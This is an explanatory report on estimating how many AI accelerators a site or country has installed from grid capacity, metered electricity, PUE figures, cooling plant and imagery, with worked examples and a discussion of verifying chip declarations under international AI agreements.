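# Inferring installed accelerator capacity from data-center power, cooling and construction records

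## What is being counted, and why electricity limits it

AI accelerators are processors built for training and running AI models. They use a great deal of electricity, and nearly all of it leaves the building as heat. The sites that house them therefore need industrial-scale grid connections, generators and cooling plant. Utilities meter the electricity, local authorities issue permits for the construction, and satellites photograph the sites. An outsider can try to estimate from these records how many accelerators a company or country has installed.

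The estimate could matter for international agreements on AI. Suppose a state joins one and files an initial declaration that it holds 400,000 AI chips. The other parties are unlikely to get inside every building in the country, but they can check whether its electricity use and data centers are consistent with that number. Too much power for the declared stock would suggest that the state left chips off the list, and too little would suggest that it inflated the declaration. A state might inflate its declaration if the agreement set later limits as a share of the starting stock.

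### From chip to campus

The familiar accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. An accelerator sits in a server, a computer that typically holds four or eight of them together with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Servers slide into a rack, a steel cabinet about the height of a door. Rows of racks fill a data hall, a room with its own share of power and cooling, and a large building may contain many halls. For example, the developer Khazna planned its Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates as 20 halls of 5 megawatts (MW) each. Several such buildings on neighboring plots make a campus. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest sites, treats buildings as one data center if they are close together (under 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb) and share a hardware owner or an operator.

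The word "chip" can be ambiguous. Manufacturers cut dies from a silicon wafer and mount one or more of them in a package, which they sell as a GPU. Chip counts normally refer to packages, and the package is the sensible unit for a declaration because inspectors can see it and sales records list it. Nvidia's B200 is one package with two dies. Its GB200 "superchip" joins two B200s to a central processor, and a GB200 NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 B200s. A declaration of "50,000 GB200s" could therefore mean 50,000 or 100,000 GPUs, though Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that industry sources usually mean individual B200s when they use such phrases.

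### The path of power and heat

Electricity reaches a large campus over high-voltage lines. Transformers at the substation step the voltage down, and cables carry the power to the buildings, where it passes through more transformers, switchgear and batteries that bridge the gap until the backup generators start. Power supplies near the servers convert alternating current to direct current, and regulators beside each chip lower the voltage to about one volt. Every stage loses a little energy as heat. Some operators also run gas turbines on site. Engineers call this behind-the-meter generation because power produced and used on site never passes through the utility's meter.

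A chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy, so practically all the electricity it uses becomes heat. Fans, or metal plates with liquid running through them, take the heat off the chip. In most large sites, a water loop then carries it out of the hall to equipment on the roof or beside the building. Chillers reject the heat through a refrigerant circuit, as a refrigerator does, and cooling towers reject it by evaporating water. The cooling plant is useful evidence because its size has to match the heat load and much of it stands outdoors. Epoch AI uses the combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation to tell an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. Not every AI data center has all three in plain view. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

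IT power and facility power are easy to confuse. IT power is what the servers, storage and network equipment draw. Facility power is everything the site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility energy to IT energy over a period, usually a year, and cannot fall below 1.0. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, according to Epoch AI, against an industry average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more. At these ratios, an analyst who mistook facility power for IT power would overcount the chips by 9% to 44%. Peak PUE is the ratio of the most power the facility can draw to the most its computing equipment can draw. It is usually somewhat higher than the annual figure because cooling draws the most power on the hottest days.

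### Chips, capacity and computation

An agreement might limit the number of chips, their computing capacity, or the computing they actually do over some period. Capacity is the most computing the chips could do. Analysts commonly express it in H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, a GPU that went on sale in 2022. One H100e is the peak performance of one H100 on 8-bit numbers, close to 2,000 trillion operations a second. A newer chip may count for several H100e and an older one for a fraction of one. The computing actually done also depends on how long the chips run and how heavily they are used.

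Google's data center in Omaha shows that chip count, computing capacity and power can diverge. Epoch AI estimates that the site has the capacity of 199,000 H100s (199,000 H100e) on 237 MW of IT power, but that it runs on several generations of Google's TPUs and has no H100s. For the third quarter of 2028, it projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW. Power rises by two thirds while capacity grows four and a half times, because the later chips do much more computation per watt. Capacity at the industry's largest sites has also risen quickly. The leading sites of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected 1.4 million at xAI's Colossus 2 in 2026.

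An agreement may well need more than one of these quantities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would limit computing done, by banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and capacity, by banning concentrations of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would have to find and count physical chips to enforce either rule.

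Electrical records have a similar ambiguity. Power is the rate of energy use, measured in megawatts (MW), so a constant load of 130 MW would consume about 1.14 million megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy in a year. Transformers, grid connections and chillers are rated in megawatts, so their ratings are evidence of how much equipment a site could run. An electricity bill mostly records megawatt-hours, which depend on both how much equipment there is and how heavily it is used. For example, 100,000 chips at half load would give the same annual total as 50,000 at full load.

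### What 100,000 chips need

Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, which is the thermal design power (TDP) of the chip alone. At that rating, 100,000 H100s would draw 70 MW, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give about 130 MW. They use the data sheet for Nvidia's eight-GPU server, which can draw 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The server's processors, memory, fans and network cards account for the difference. The 130 MW figure excludes the switches that connect the servers and the plant that cools them. Scher and Thiergart compare the power use of 5,000 H100s, around 6 MW, to that of 5,500 American homes. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would use as much power as about 110,000 homes.

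A real site of this size provides a rough check. xAI opened its first Colossus supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 with 100,000 GPUs. The city's utility estimated that it would use up to 150 MW of power and up to a million gallons of cooling water a day (Fortune, 2024). The power estimate works out to 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, about what one would expect once switches and cooling are included with the servers. The water estimate provides a second check, because evaporating a million gallons a day removes a little over 100 MW of heat. The match is loose, since some of the water would drain away unevaporated and the site also has chillers that need none, but the two estimates imply a facility of the same order of size. The site later grew to 200,000 GPUs and xAI's total power request rose to 300 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center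 Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so the ratio stayed at 1.5 kilowatts per GPU. These power and water figures are all planned or requested amounts, not metered use.

An estimate of xAI's chip count based only on the utility's deliveries would have been too low. In January 2025, the building already held 100,000 GPUs, but the utility was still working to meet xAI's first requests for power, Fortune (2025) reported. The company also had gas turbines on the site. By that April, a photographer in an airplane could count 35 of them, although xAI had permits for only 15.

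Once all sources of power are included, electricity sets a ceiling on how many chips can run. A site with 30 MW cannot run 100,000 H100s anywhere near their rated power. If a country's data centers together draw too little power for the declared stock, some of the declared chips are idle or do not exist. The ceiling applies only to chips that are switched on, since a chip in a warehouse draws nothing. A large load also does not prove that a site has accelerators, because 130 MW can equally well serve web search, company databases or bitcoin mining. Getting from megawatts to a number of chips therefore takes several further ratios, each with its own error, and the combined error determines how tight a national estimate can be.

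### Power and imagery in proposals for verification

Nearly all researchers who design verification for AI agreements include electricity monitoring or satellite images among their methods, but they seldom rank them first. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and classes energy monitoring and remote sensing as national technical means, an arms-control term for monitoring that a state can do without the other side's consent. A state could obtain grid data through espionage or place devices that measure activity on the grid. It would then convert the energy reaching a data center into an approximate number of operations, which is the third quantity above, not a count of chips. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that such coarse measurements may detect only large violations. They add that a state could evade detection by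 putting the data center inside a power plant, or by building it underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water.

The method Scher and Thiergart call power accounting comes closest to testing a declaration. Inspectors take the declared number and type of chips at a known site, calculate how much power those chips should draw, and compare this with what the site actually draws. An excess would point to undeclared chips. The method gets difficult, they note, when old and new chips share a building or when the building also houses other computing, and both situations are normal.

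Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about using power to find sites that a state has not declared. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many locations, so a state could split 100,000 chips into 20 clusters of 5,000, each drawing about 6 MW. They cite an estimate that some 500 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and any of these could house such a cluster without a new grid connection. Detection also gets harder as performance per watt improves, by about 1.6-fold a year. They advise tracking chips from the factory onward and using the search for secret data centers as a supplement, although they think the search could work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. The later draft treaty sets a much lower limit of 16 H100e. Sixteen H100s in their servers draw around 20 kilowatts, about as much as eighteen houses, which is far too little for such a search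 to detect. That draft still lists power monitoring among the ways to locate existing chips, alongside supply-chain records, whistleblowers and inspections.

How much a power measurement can reveal depends heavily on access to the data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification, one of which uses sensors such as power meters inside the data center, close to the chips, to check that declared work adds up to the expected total. It lists satellite images only among "less robust" supplements. Yet the scheme also requires states to rule out hidden data centers, which a meter inside a declared building cannot detect. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect unilateral methods, including satellite imagery, to show the broad shape of another state's investment in computing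 and power infrastructure, but not to reveal in any detail what the computers are doing.

According to a report by the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research computing power and its governance, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. They said the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from an image. The report concedes that no satellite image can show a GPU, but maintains that images can confirm construction independently of company announcements and support broad estimates of a site's capacity.

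The objection seems right about chip type, at least for images alone, because a roof looks the same over an H100 as over its successor. The evidence since then on power is mixed. The Federation reports that Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus, based on the cooling equipment visible from above, gave roughly 200 to 500 MW. The published 300 MW falls within that range, but at 1.5 kilowatts per chip the range corresponds to about 130,000 to 330,000 chips, at a site whose owner had announced 200,000. Errors of this size would partly cancel across a country's many sites if they were independent, but not if they came from a shared assumption, such as the wrong chip generation or too low a PUE.

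## From megawatts to a chip count

An analyst can estimate a chip count from power ratings or from meter readings, using a different formula for each. The formulas tend to err in opposite directions, so an analyst with both kinds of record can set lower and upper bounds on the number of chips.

### The capacity route and the energy route

The capacity route starts from the most power a facility can draw. Dividing this by the peak PUE gives the power available to computing equipment. Part of the building may still be empty, so the analyst multiplies by the occupancy, o, which is the fraction of the built IT capacity that has equipment in it. Some of that equipment may be ordinary servers, so the next factor is the accelerator share, s, the fraction of IT power that goes to accelerator servers and their networking. The last step is to divide by p, the IT power that one chip takes up together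 with its portion of the server, switches and storage:

chips = facility power × o × s / (peak PUE × p)

The energy route starts from E, the energy a facility uses in a year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives its average power, and dividing by the annual PUE leaves the average power of the computing equipment. Equipment usually draws less than its rating, so the analyst also divides by the load factor, u, which is average power over rated power:

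chips = (E / 8,760 hours) × s / (PUE × u × p)

Occupancy does not appear here, because an empty rack uses no electricity.

Outsiders rarely know o or u. If they set o to 1, assuming a full building, the capacity route gives a ceiling, the largest number of chips the building could run at rated power. If they set u to 1, assuming every chip runs at full load all year, the energy route gives a floor, the smallest number of chips that could have used the metered energy. When s is the same in both formulas, the floor divided by the ceiling equals o × u. For example, if a building is 80% full and its equipment runs at 70% load, the floor is 56% of the ceiling.

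An error in s or p moves the floor and the ceiling together, so the true count can fall outside the range between them. The share, s, matters most. Gartner (2026) forecasts that AI servers will account for 31% of the world's data-center electricity in 2026, so an analyst who assumed s = 1 for a typical country would overcount about threefold. The correct share can also differ between the capacity and energy routes. If accelerators take up half of a site's IT capacity and run at 80% load while the other servers run at 40%, the accelerators use two thirds of the energy, so s is 0.5 for the capacity route and 0.67 for the energy route.

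The ceiling fails if chips run below their rated power by design. Nvidia describes the H100's 700 watts as a configurable maximum, and its user guide for the H100 server covers power capping. For the newer GB200 rack, Nvidia (2025) supplies software that lets operators choose a power profile for each type of work. A site can hold more chips than the capacity route allows if it caps their power or keeps some switched off, as spares or in rotation. The floor still holds in both cases, but it is less informative because the true number is even further above it. The floor fails if the analyst sets s too high, or p or PUE too low.

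### Power per chip

Calculating p for the H100 takes three steps. Eight chips at their rated 700 watts draw 5.6 kilowatts in total, which matches the power consumption that Nvidia's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* lists for the board that carries them. Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for the complete server, or 1.82 times as much. This ratio, the server overhead, brings the power per chip to 1.275 kilowatts. Epoch AI adds 14%, an IT overhead of 1.14, for the switches that link servers together, the storage and some ordinary computers for management. It bases this figure on expert advice and on a reference design for the GB200 rack. The result is 0.7 × 1.82 × 1.14, or about 1.45 kilowatts per chip, roughly twice the rating of the chip alone.

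Patel and Nishball (2025) report in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that each of the 72 B200s in the GB200 rack runs at up to 1,200 watts. Epoch AI derives a combined factor of 1.74 for server and IT overhead from the rack's specifications, and it uses the same factor for servers without Nvidia chips. That makes p about 2.09 kilowatts. Removing the IT overhead leaves 1.83 kilowatts per chip, or 132 kilowatts for the rack.

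This figure matches the power-supply rating that Supermicro gives for its version of the rack, but Supermicro puts the operating power at 125 to 135 kilowatts and Nvidia puts it at about 120. With the same IT overhead, p could therefore be anywhere from 1.90 to 2.14 kilowatts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, uses a lower figure still. It allows 1.87 kilowatts per chip with the host processor, the network cards and even a share of the cooling included. So p is uncertain by 10% or so even when the analyst knows exactly which chip a site has. (Anyone who simply added up the power supplies would be much further off. The rack has eight shelves of 33 kilowatts each, and half of them are spares.)

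Published overhead factors vary more widely than this, partly because they cover different things. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents an older database of GPU clusters, multiplies chip power by 1.82. It describes the factor as covering switches and storage, but 1.82 is also the ratio of server power to chip power, which excludes equipment outside the server. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites the same server specifications and arrives at 2.03. Multiplying 1.82 by the 1.14 for IT overhead gives 2.08, so the difference between 1.82 and 2.03 is about what external switches and storage would add. A third factor, 2.5, comes from Epoch AI's estimate that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. It covers the whole facility, including cooling, and is close to 1.74 times a PUE of 1.4. An analyst who used 2.5 to calculate p and then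 divided by PUE would count the cooling twice and miss about 30% of the chips.

The server overhead factor also falls as chips become more powerful. Everything other than the GPUs takes about 575 watts per chip in the H100 server and about 630 watts in the GB200 rack. Around 150 of those 630 watts go to the central processor and its connections, since TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-spec Blackwell B200 AI GPU uses 1200W of power* gives 300 watts for the processor that each pair of GPUs shares. The rest goes to switches, network cards, drives, fans and conversion losses. The chip's own rating has risen by 500 watts, while the power for everything else has risen by only about 55, so the factor has dropped from 1.82 to about 1.53. Applying the H100's factors to a GB200 site would put p at 2.49 kilowatts and undercount the chips by 16%.

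Chips with the same name can have different power ratings. The H100 also comes as a plug-in card rated at 300 to 350 watts, half the power of the usual version. In Nvidia's eight-chip servers, the B200 runs at around 1,000 watts, according to TweakTown. A hardware comparison by Sun lists such a server at about 14.3 kilowatts, which implies a server overhead of 1.79.

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that a single factor for all chips is a limitation of their data, and they recommend separate factors for different chips and cluster designs. They compared their estimates with the power that owners reported and found a correlation of 0.97. This is limited evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were 20% too low, and because some owners reported IT power while others reported the power of the whole facility.

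### PUE in practice

The capacity route needs peak PUE and the energy route needs the annual average, and mixing them up biases the count. If a site has an annual PUE of 1.09 and a peak PUE of 1.2, an analyst who applied the annual figure to its grid connection capacity would overcount the chips by 10%. Operators usually publish only the annual figure, so analysts often have to guess the peak. Unless it has site-specific evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large fleets of data centers) and 1.4 for other operators.

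Those defaults are based on the annual averages already mentioned, 1.44 for large sites (from the Uptime Institute, a data-center advisory firm) and 1.09 for Google. They also draw on a SemiAnalysis figure of 1.35 for a typical colocation site, a data center whose owner rents space to other companies. The default peak of 1.4 is below Uptime's annual average of 1.44, even though a peak should be higher than an average. The default makes sense only if AI data centers are more efficient than other large sites.

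Specialized AI data centers probably have a lower PUE than the average data center. A 2024 US government study, cited by Epoch AI, put the average PUE in 2023 at 1.14 for specialized AI data centers and 1.43 for all US data centers. Pilz and colleagues assume that this gap has stayed constant and arrive at 1.10 for AI sites in 2025. For a given facility power, using a PUE of 1.1 instead of 1.4 raises the estimated chip count by 27%.

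An analyst who estimates a chip count from national electricity use needs an average PUE that weights sites by their IT power. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.52, but it gives a small server room the same weight as a huge campus. Suppose a country has one campus with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2, plus ten sites with 1 MW each and a PUE of 1.8. The unweighted average is 1.75, but the country uses 138 MW to run 110 MW of computing equipment, a PUE of 1.25. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) weights the survey results by capacity and gets 1.36. Using 1.52 instead would lower the chip count by about a tenth.

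Climate explains part of the variation in PUE between countries. In *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size*, Dietrich and Donnellan (2025) analyzed 519 data centers, about 5% of the world's total. In China 78% had a PUE below 1.5, compared with just over half in North America and Europe and 27% in Latin America and in the Middle East and Africa. They attribute the weaker results to hot climates, simpler cooling systems and a lack of skilled staff, though some sites in the Middle East still achieve less than 1.3. Operators that cool by evaporation can often lower their PUE by using more water, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a white paper that Amazon's cloud division paid for and that appears on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website. Google's worldwide average would be a poor guide for a country that is building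 AI data centers in the desert.

PUE calculations also count the fans inside servers as IT equipment, although they are there for cooling, and this directly affects chip counts. *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), a handbook from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for inspecting the energy efficiency of data centers, classifies them the same way. Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power, 10 MW of which goes to server fans, and uses another 20 MW for cooling and losses. Its PUE is 1.20. The operator then replaces the fans with a liquid loop whose pumps use 3 MW and count as part of the building. Total power falls from 120 to 113 MW, but IT power falls to 90 MW, so the PUE rises to 1.26 even though the number of chips is the same. An analyst who used the new PUE with a value of p from fan-cooled servers would undercount the chips by 10%.

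### Legal limits and whether to trust reported PUE

Governments increasingly set limits on PUE. The table gives China's and Germany's limits and the EU's proposal, as reported in November 2025 (Judge 2025, *China*). Beijing's limit comes from the municipal government's *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案*, a plan to upgrade the city's existing data centers by 2027.

| Jurisdiction | Existing data centers | New data centers |
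|---|---|---|
| China | below 1.5 by the end of 2025 | below 1.3 for large sites; 1.25 or lower in national hubs |
| Beijing | 1.35 | |
| Germany | 1.5 by 2027, 1.3 by 2030 | 1.2 within two years of opening |
| EU (proposed) | 1.5 by 2030 | design value of 1.3; 1.4 in operation within three years |

Xinhua's *China sets green targets for data centers* (2024) reported that China aimed to bring its national average power usage effectiveness (PUE) below 1.5 by 2025. A target or limit is weaker evidence than a measurement because it doesn't show what the country achieved. The survey figures for China are encouraging, though Judge notes that relatively few Chinese operators took part in Uptime's 2025 survey.

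Limits on PUE also give operators a reason to understate it. An operator could report the design value or a reading from a cool month, or count some of the cooling as IT equipment. China's inspection rules address each of these. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology requires a full year of continuous measurement, makes operators state the design and measured values separately, and specifies where the meters go. IT energy, for instance, is measured at the output of the uninterruptible power supply, the battery system that protects the servers. A pump or fan unit on the same battery circuit would still count as IT energy unless someone subtracted it.

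Operators first report on their own facilities, and inspectors then review the reports, visit the sites and compare the figures with original records, bills and meter certificates. The Shanghai municipal government used the same sequence in 2026, when it told operators of computing facilities to file their reports by September 11. These checks could catch careless reporting or a dishonest company, but they are less useful against a dishonest state because the inspectors work for it.

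A state that wanted to hide chips would have to overstate its PUE. Suppose a group of sites draws 100 MW on average and has a true PUE of 1.15, but the state declares 1.5. The other parties would then estimate 67 MW of IT power instead of 87. The missing 20 MW could run 14,000 H100s at full load. Operators who face a legal limit on PUE have a reason to understate it, which would make outsiders overestimate the number of chips. PUE reports that companies filed with energy regulators before an agreement was under discussion are therefore useful evidence against a later, higher claim. A high claim could also be awkward for the state. If China declared 1.5 for data centers in Beijing, it would be admitting that they exceed the city's limit.

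Inspectors with access to a site wouldn't need to rely on reports. Nearly all operators already have the data to calculate PUE, according to Donnellan and colleagues, and there is an international standard for measuring it (ISO, 2026). Without access, an analyst can set PUE to 1.0, its physical minimum. This gives an upper limit on IT power that false reports can't change, but it overestimates IT power by about half for an average site in Uptime's survey.

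### A 100 MW facility

If a facility can draw 100 MW and its operator has filled it with accelerators, o and s are both 1. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 71.4 MW is available for computing equipment, enough for about 49,000 H100s at 1.45 kW per H100. At a peak PUE of 1.2, 83.3 MW is available, enough for about 57,000.

The same building would hold fewer GB200-generation chips, but they would provide more computing capacity in total. DataCrunch, a cloud company, lists 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for each of these chips and 1,979 trillion for the H100, so each GB200-generation chip counts as about 2.5 H100e. SemiAnalysis gives the same ratio for 16-bit operations.

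| Chip | p | Peak PUE 1.4 | Peak PUE 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.45 kW | 49,000 chips (49,000 H100e) | 57,000 chips (57,000 H100e) |
| B200 in GB200 racks | 2.09 kW | 34,000 chips (86,000 H100e) | 40,000 chips (101,000 H100e) |

Power capping would raise these ceilings. If the operator limited each H100 to 350 watts and the rest of the equipment drew as much as before, p would fall to 1.10 kilowatts. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the building could then run about 65,000 chips, a third more than the table allows. The plug-in H100, which draws at most 350 watts, reaches 76% of the speed of the 700-watt version. If capped chips slowed down by the same amount, the 65,000 would do about as much computing as 49,000 at full power. A company would therefore have little reason to buy the extra 16,000, but a state might want them if it planned to leave an agreement later and move them to a site with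 more power.

Suppose the site also has an electricity meter, which records 525,600 MWh over a year, an average of 60 MW. If the annual PUE is 1.3, the computing equipment draws 46 MW on average. That is enough to run about 32,000 H100s at full load, so the site has at least 32,000 and, assuming no capping or idle stock, at most 49,000. These records can't distinguish a full building whose chips run at 65% load from a building that is 65% full and runs at full load.

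If the analyst doesn't know the chip type either, the range widens to between 22,000 and 49,000 chips. The low end assumes all B200s at full load, and the high end assumes all H100s in a full building. Computing capacity ranges from 32,000 H100e if the chips are H100s to 86,000 H100e if they are B200s.

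## Electricity consumption records

The energy route requires E, the electricity consumption of a site or of all a country's data centers. Utilities measure it for billing, but outsiders usually see only totals that include other customers' use. The table lists records from most to least detailed.

| Record | Who holds it | Public? | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval readings for one customer | Utility and customer | No | E for one site, its peak load and its daily pattern |
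| Monthly bills | Utility and customer | Rarely | E for one site, often with each month's peak |
| Utility sales by customer class | Utility and statistics agency | Yes, in the US | E for a class that includes data centers |
| Regional load | Grid operator | In many countries, often by the hour | A total from which to subtract all other use |
| National data-center totals | Statistics agencies and researchers | Yes, where they exist | E for all the country's data centers |

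None of these records separates accelerators from other computing, so s has to come from another source. Public access is also uncommon. The IEA (International Energy Agency) found that open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

### From one meter to a whole grid

A large customer's meter typically records energy use every 15 minutes or every hour. These readings supply E. The highest reading also gives a better floor on the chip count than the annual average does, because the equipment on site at that moment must have been able to draw that much power. For example, the 100 MW building's average load of 60 MW implied at least 32,000 H100s. If its meter also recorded a peak of 75 MW when the PUE was 1.4, the floor would rise to about 37,000.

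Monthly bills don't show how consumption varies during the day, but they often record peak demand because many utilities charge large customers separately for it. The utility and the customer each have a copy of the bill, which makes it harder to falsify afterward, at least where the state doesn't control both.

Sales by customer class are much less informative. US utilities report them every year to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), but the only classes are residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, as Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026) explains. Data centers mostly fall under commercial, along with shops, offices and schools. EIA estimates that servers alone used 7% of commercial electricity in 2025. Commercial electricity use grew by 2.9% that year, and EIA expected it to grow by 3.7% in 2026, according to Enerdata's *US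 electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). This growth is consistent with a data-center boom, but the class totals don't show how large the boom is.

Some utilities publish a finer breakdown. Dominion Energy, the largest seller of electricity in Virginia, told investors that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. In Oregon, consultants working for the state estimated that the data-center share rose from 3% in 2015 to about 23% in 2025.

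Grid operators' figures for regional load are timely, but an analyst has to subtract everything that isn't a data center, and a small percentage error in that larger load can cause a large percentage error in the data-center estimate. Suppose a region averages 10 gigawatts (GW), of which data centers use 1 GW. A 3% error in the estimate for the other 9 GW is 270 MW, enough for about 155,000 H100s at a PUE of 1.2. Subtraction works better where data centers account for most of the change in load, as in Oregon, where they account for about 96% of the growth in electricity sales from 2020 to 2025.

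A large data center is far easier to notice in a small country's electricity records. Ireland's data centers used 7,663 gigawatt-hours in 2025, according to the website Inzonex. A new site with 100,000 H100s, running constantly at 130 MW, would add 15% to that figure, but about 0.03% to the total electricity use of the United States.

### A new data center in the record

The load of a new data center tends to rise in a recognizable pattern. During construction, the site draws a megawatt or two for tools, lighting and offices. The load first rises substantially when the operator connects the building and starts its power and cooling equipment. It then climbs in stages as technicians fill one hall after another, and levels off at a high value that changes little between day and night. According to the IEA, operators fill data centers progressively and often begin with a larger grid connection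 than they need. The load looks flat partly because 15-minute meter readings average out the swings in AI servers' power, which can exceed half of rated capacity within a second.

Annual electricity use gives too low an estimate of the chips installed at year-end if the load grew during the year. If a site's load rises evenly from zero to 100 MW between January and December, its average is 50 MW, and the formula gives half the number of chips installed by the end of December. The error is smaller for a whole country. The IEA estimates that AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. With steady growth at that rate, the load at the end of a year is 22% above the year's average, so a truthful declaration dated December 31 would look about a fifth too high compared with that year's electricity figures. Using readings from the last month would remove most of the discrepancy.

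### Why a flat 10 MW load does not identify AI

An analyst reading a utility's records might find an unexplained customer drawing 10 MW around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate such a load with 10,000 H100s, but at 1.45 kilowatts per chip and a PUE of 1.2, it is closer to 5,700. They point out that a utility would certainly notice a load of this size, but that many other customers look the same. Hundreds of data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and most of them may have nothing to do with AI. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and bitcoin mines also run day and night, and large hospitals and university campuses can draw as much.

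As the load shrinks, more kinds of facility could be mistaken for a data center. At 1 MW, the analyst would also have to consider cold stores, hotels, supermarkets and telephone exchanges. At 100 kW, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the load of 100 H100s, the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of a similar size.

Looking at the building would settle many of these cases, since a hospital or a paper mill is hard to mistake for anything else. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend combining electricity records with images of the building. A hidden data center might look like a warehouse in a photograph but still draw far more power than a warehouse should. However, inspectors would first need the utility's records, and a state that is hiding chips is unlikely to volunteer them.

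### How researchers build national totals

Most countries don't meter the total electricity used by data centers, so the official figures come from models. The best-known American series is from Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory in California. In December 2024, the laboratory estimated that data centers had used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, which *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives as about 176 terawatt-hours (TWh). The laboratory's newer *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates 192 TWh, or 4.7%, for 2024. It also estimates that consumption grew 14% from 2023 to 2024, which implies a revised 2023 figure of about 168 TWh, slightly below the original.

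Smith and colleagues start with data on server and accelerator shipments from the market-research firm IDC. They estimate the number of accelerated servers installed by assuming that each lasts five years, then multiply by the average power of each type. Then they add storage and networking and multiply by a modeled PUE. This method reverses the energy route by estimating electricity use from chips, and it uses no utility sales figures.

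That is a serious limitation for verification. An analyst who took the 192 TWh as E and worked back to a chip count would mostly recover the shipment data that Smith and colleagues began with. Checking a declaration against that count would therefore compare it with sales records, although it might look like an electrical check.

The shipment data are also imprecise about location. IDC estimates shipments of custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, only worldwide, and Smith and colleagues assign all of them to the United States, though they acknowledge that Google sells computing time on TPUs in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Custom chips made up about 1.9 million (27%) of the roughly seven million accelerators shipped in 2024, so the assumption could substantially affect a national count.

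Agreement between models of data-center electricity use is weaker evidence than it appears. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* reports that US demand rose by 2% in 2025 and that data centers accounted for around half of the rise, which comes to about 41 TWh. Smith and colleagues put the growth in data-center demand that year at 22%, or 42 TWh. But Mytton notes in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the IEA extended Berkeley Lab's method to the rest of the world, so the two estimates could easily share an error. The IEA's worldwide totals for data centers are 485 TWh for 2025 and a projected 950 TWh for 2030.

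*Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard-led study, compiles data on 403 very large sites and estimates each one's consumption. According to Fortune, the published version converts power capacity into annual use and gives a total of 82 TWh. That is 43% of Berkeley Lab's figure for 2024, mainly because the study leaves out smaller data centers and any large ones the team couldn't verify. In Virginia, the study's sites account for about 15% of the state's electricity sales, whereas Dominion's figure was 28%. The percentages have different bases and cover different years, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a list of known sites misses much of the load.

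For past years, the broader estimates are fairly close. Smith and colleagues found that estimates for 2023 from several organizations ranged from about 150 to 200 TWh. Projections for 2030 are much further apart:

| Projection for US data centers in 2030 | TWh |
|---|---|
| IEA, published in 2025 | about 430 |
| EPRI (an electricity research institute), 2026 | about 390 to 800 |
| Smith and colleagues, reference case | 649 |
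| Smith and colleagues, full range | 521 to 843 |

In one scenario, Smith and colleagues raise the assumed idle power and utilization of servers that run trained AI models but leave the installed equipment unchanged. This increases consumption in 2030 from 649 to 782 TWh. Even if national consumption were measured perfectly, not knowing these two values would on its own leave the number of chips uncertain by about a fifth.

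### Surveys that would replace the models

EIA has started to collect the missing data. In March 2026, it launched pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia area, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centers (EIA, 2026). EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren that responses were voluntary. In 2024, the agency had used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners but stopped after two companies sued, Kearney reported for Reuters.

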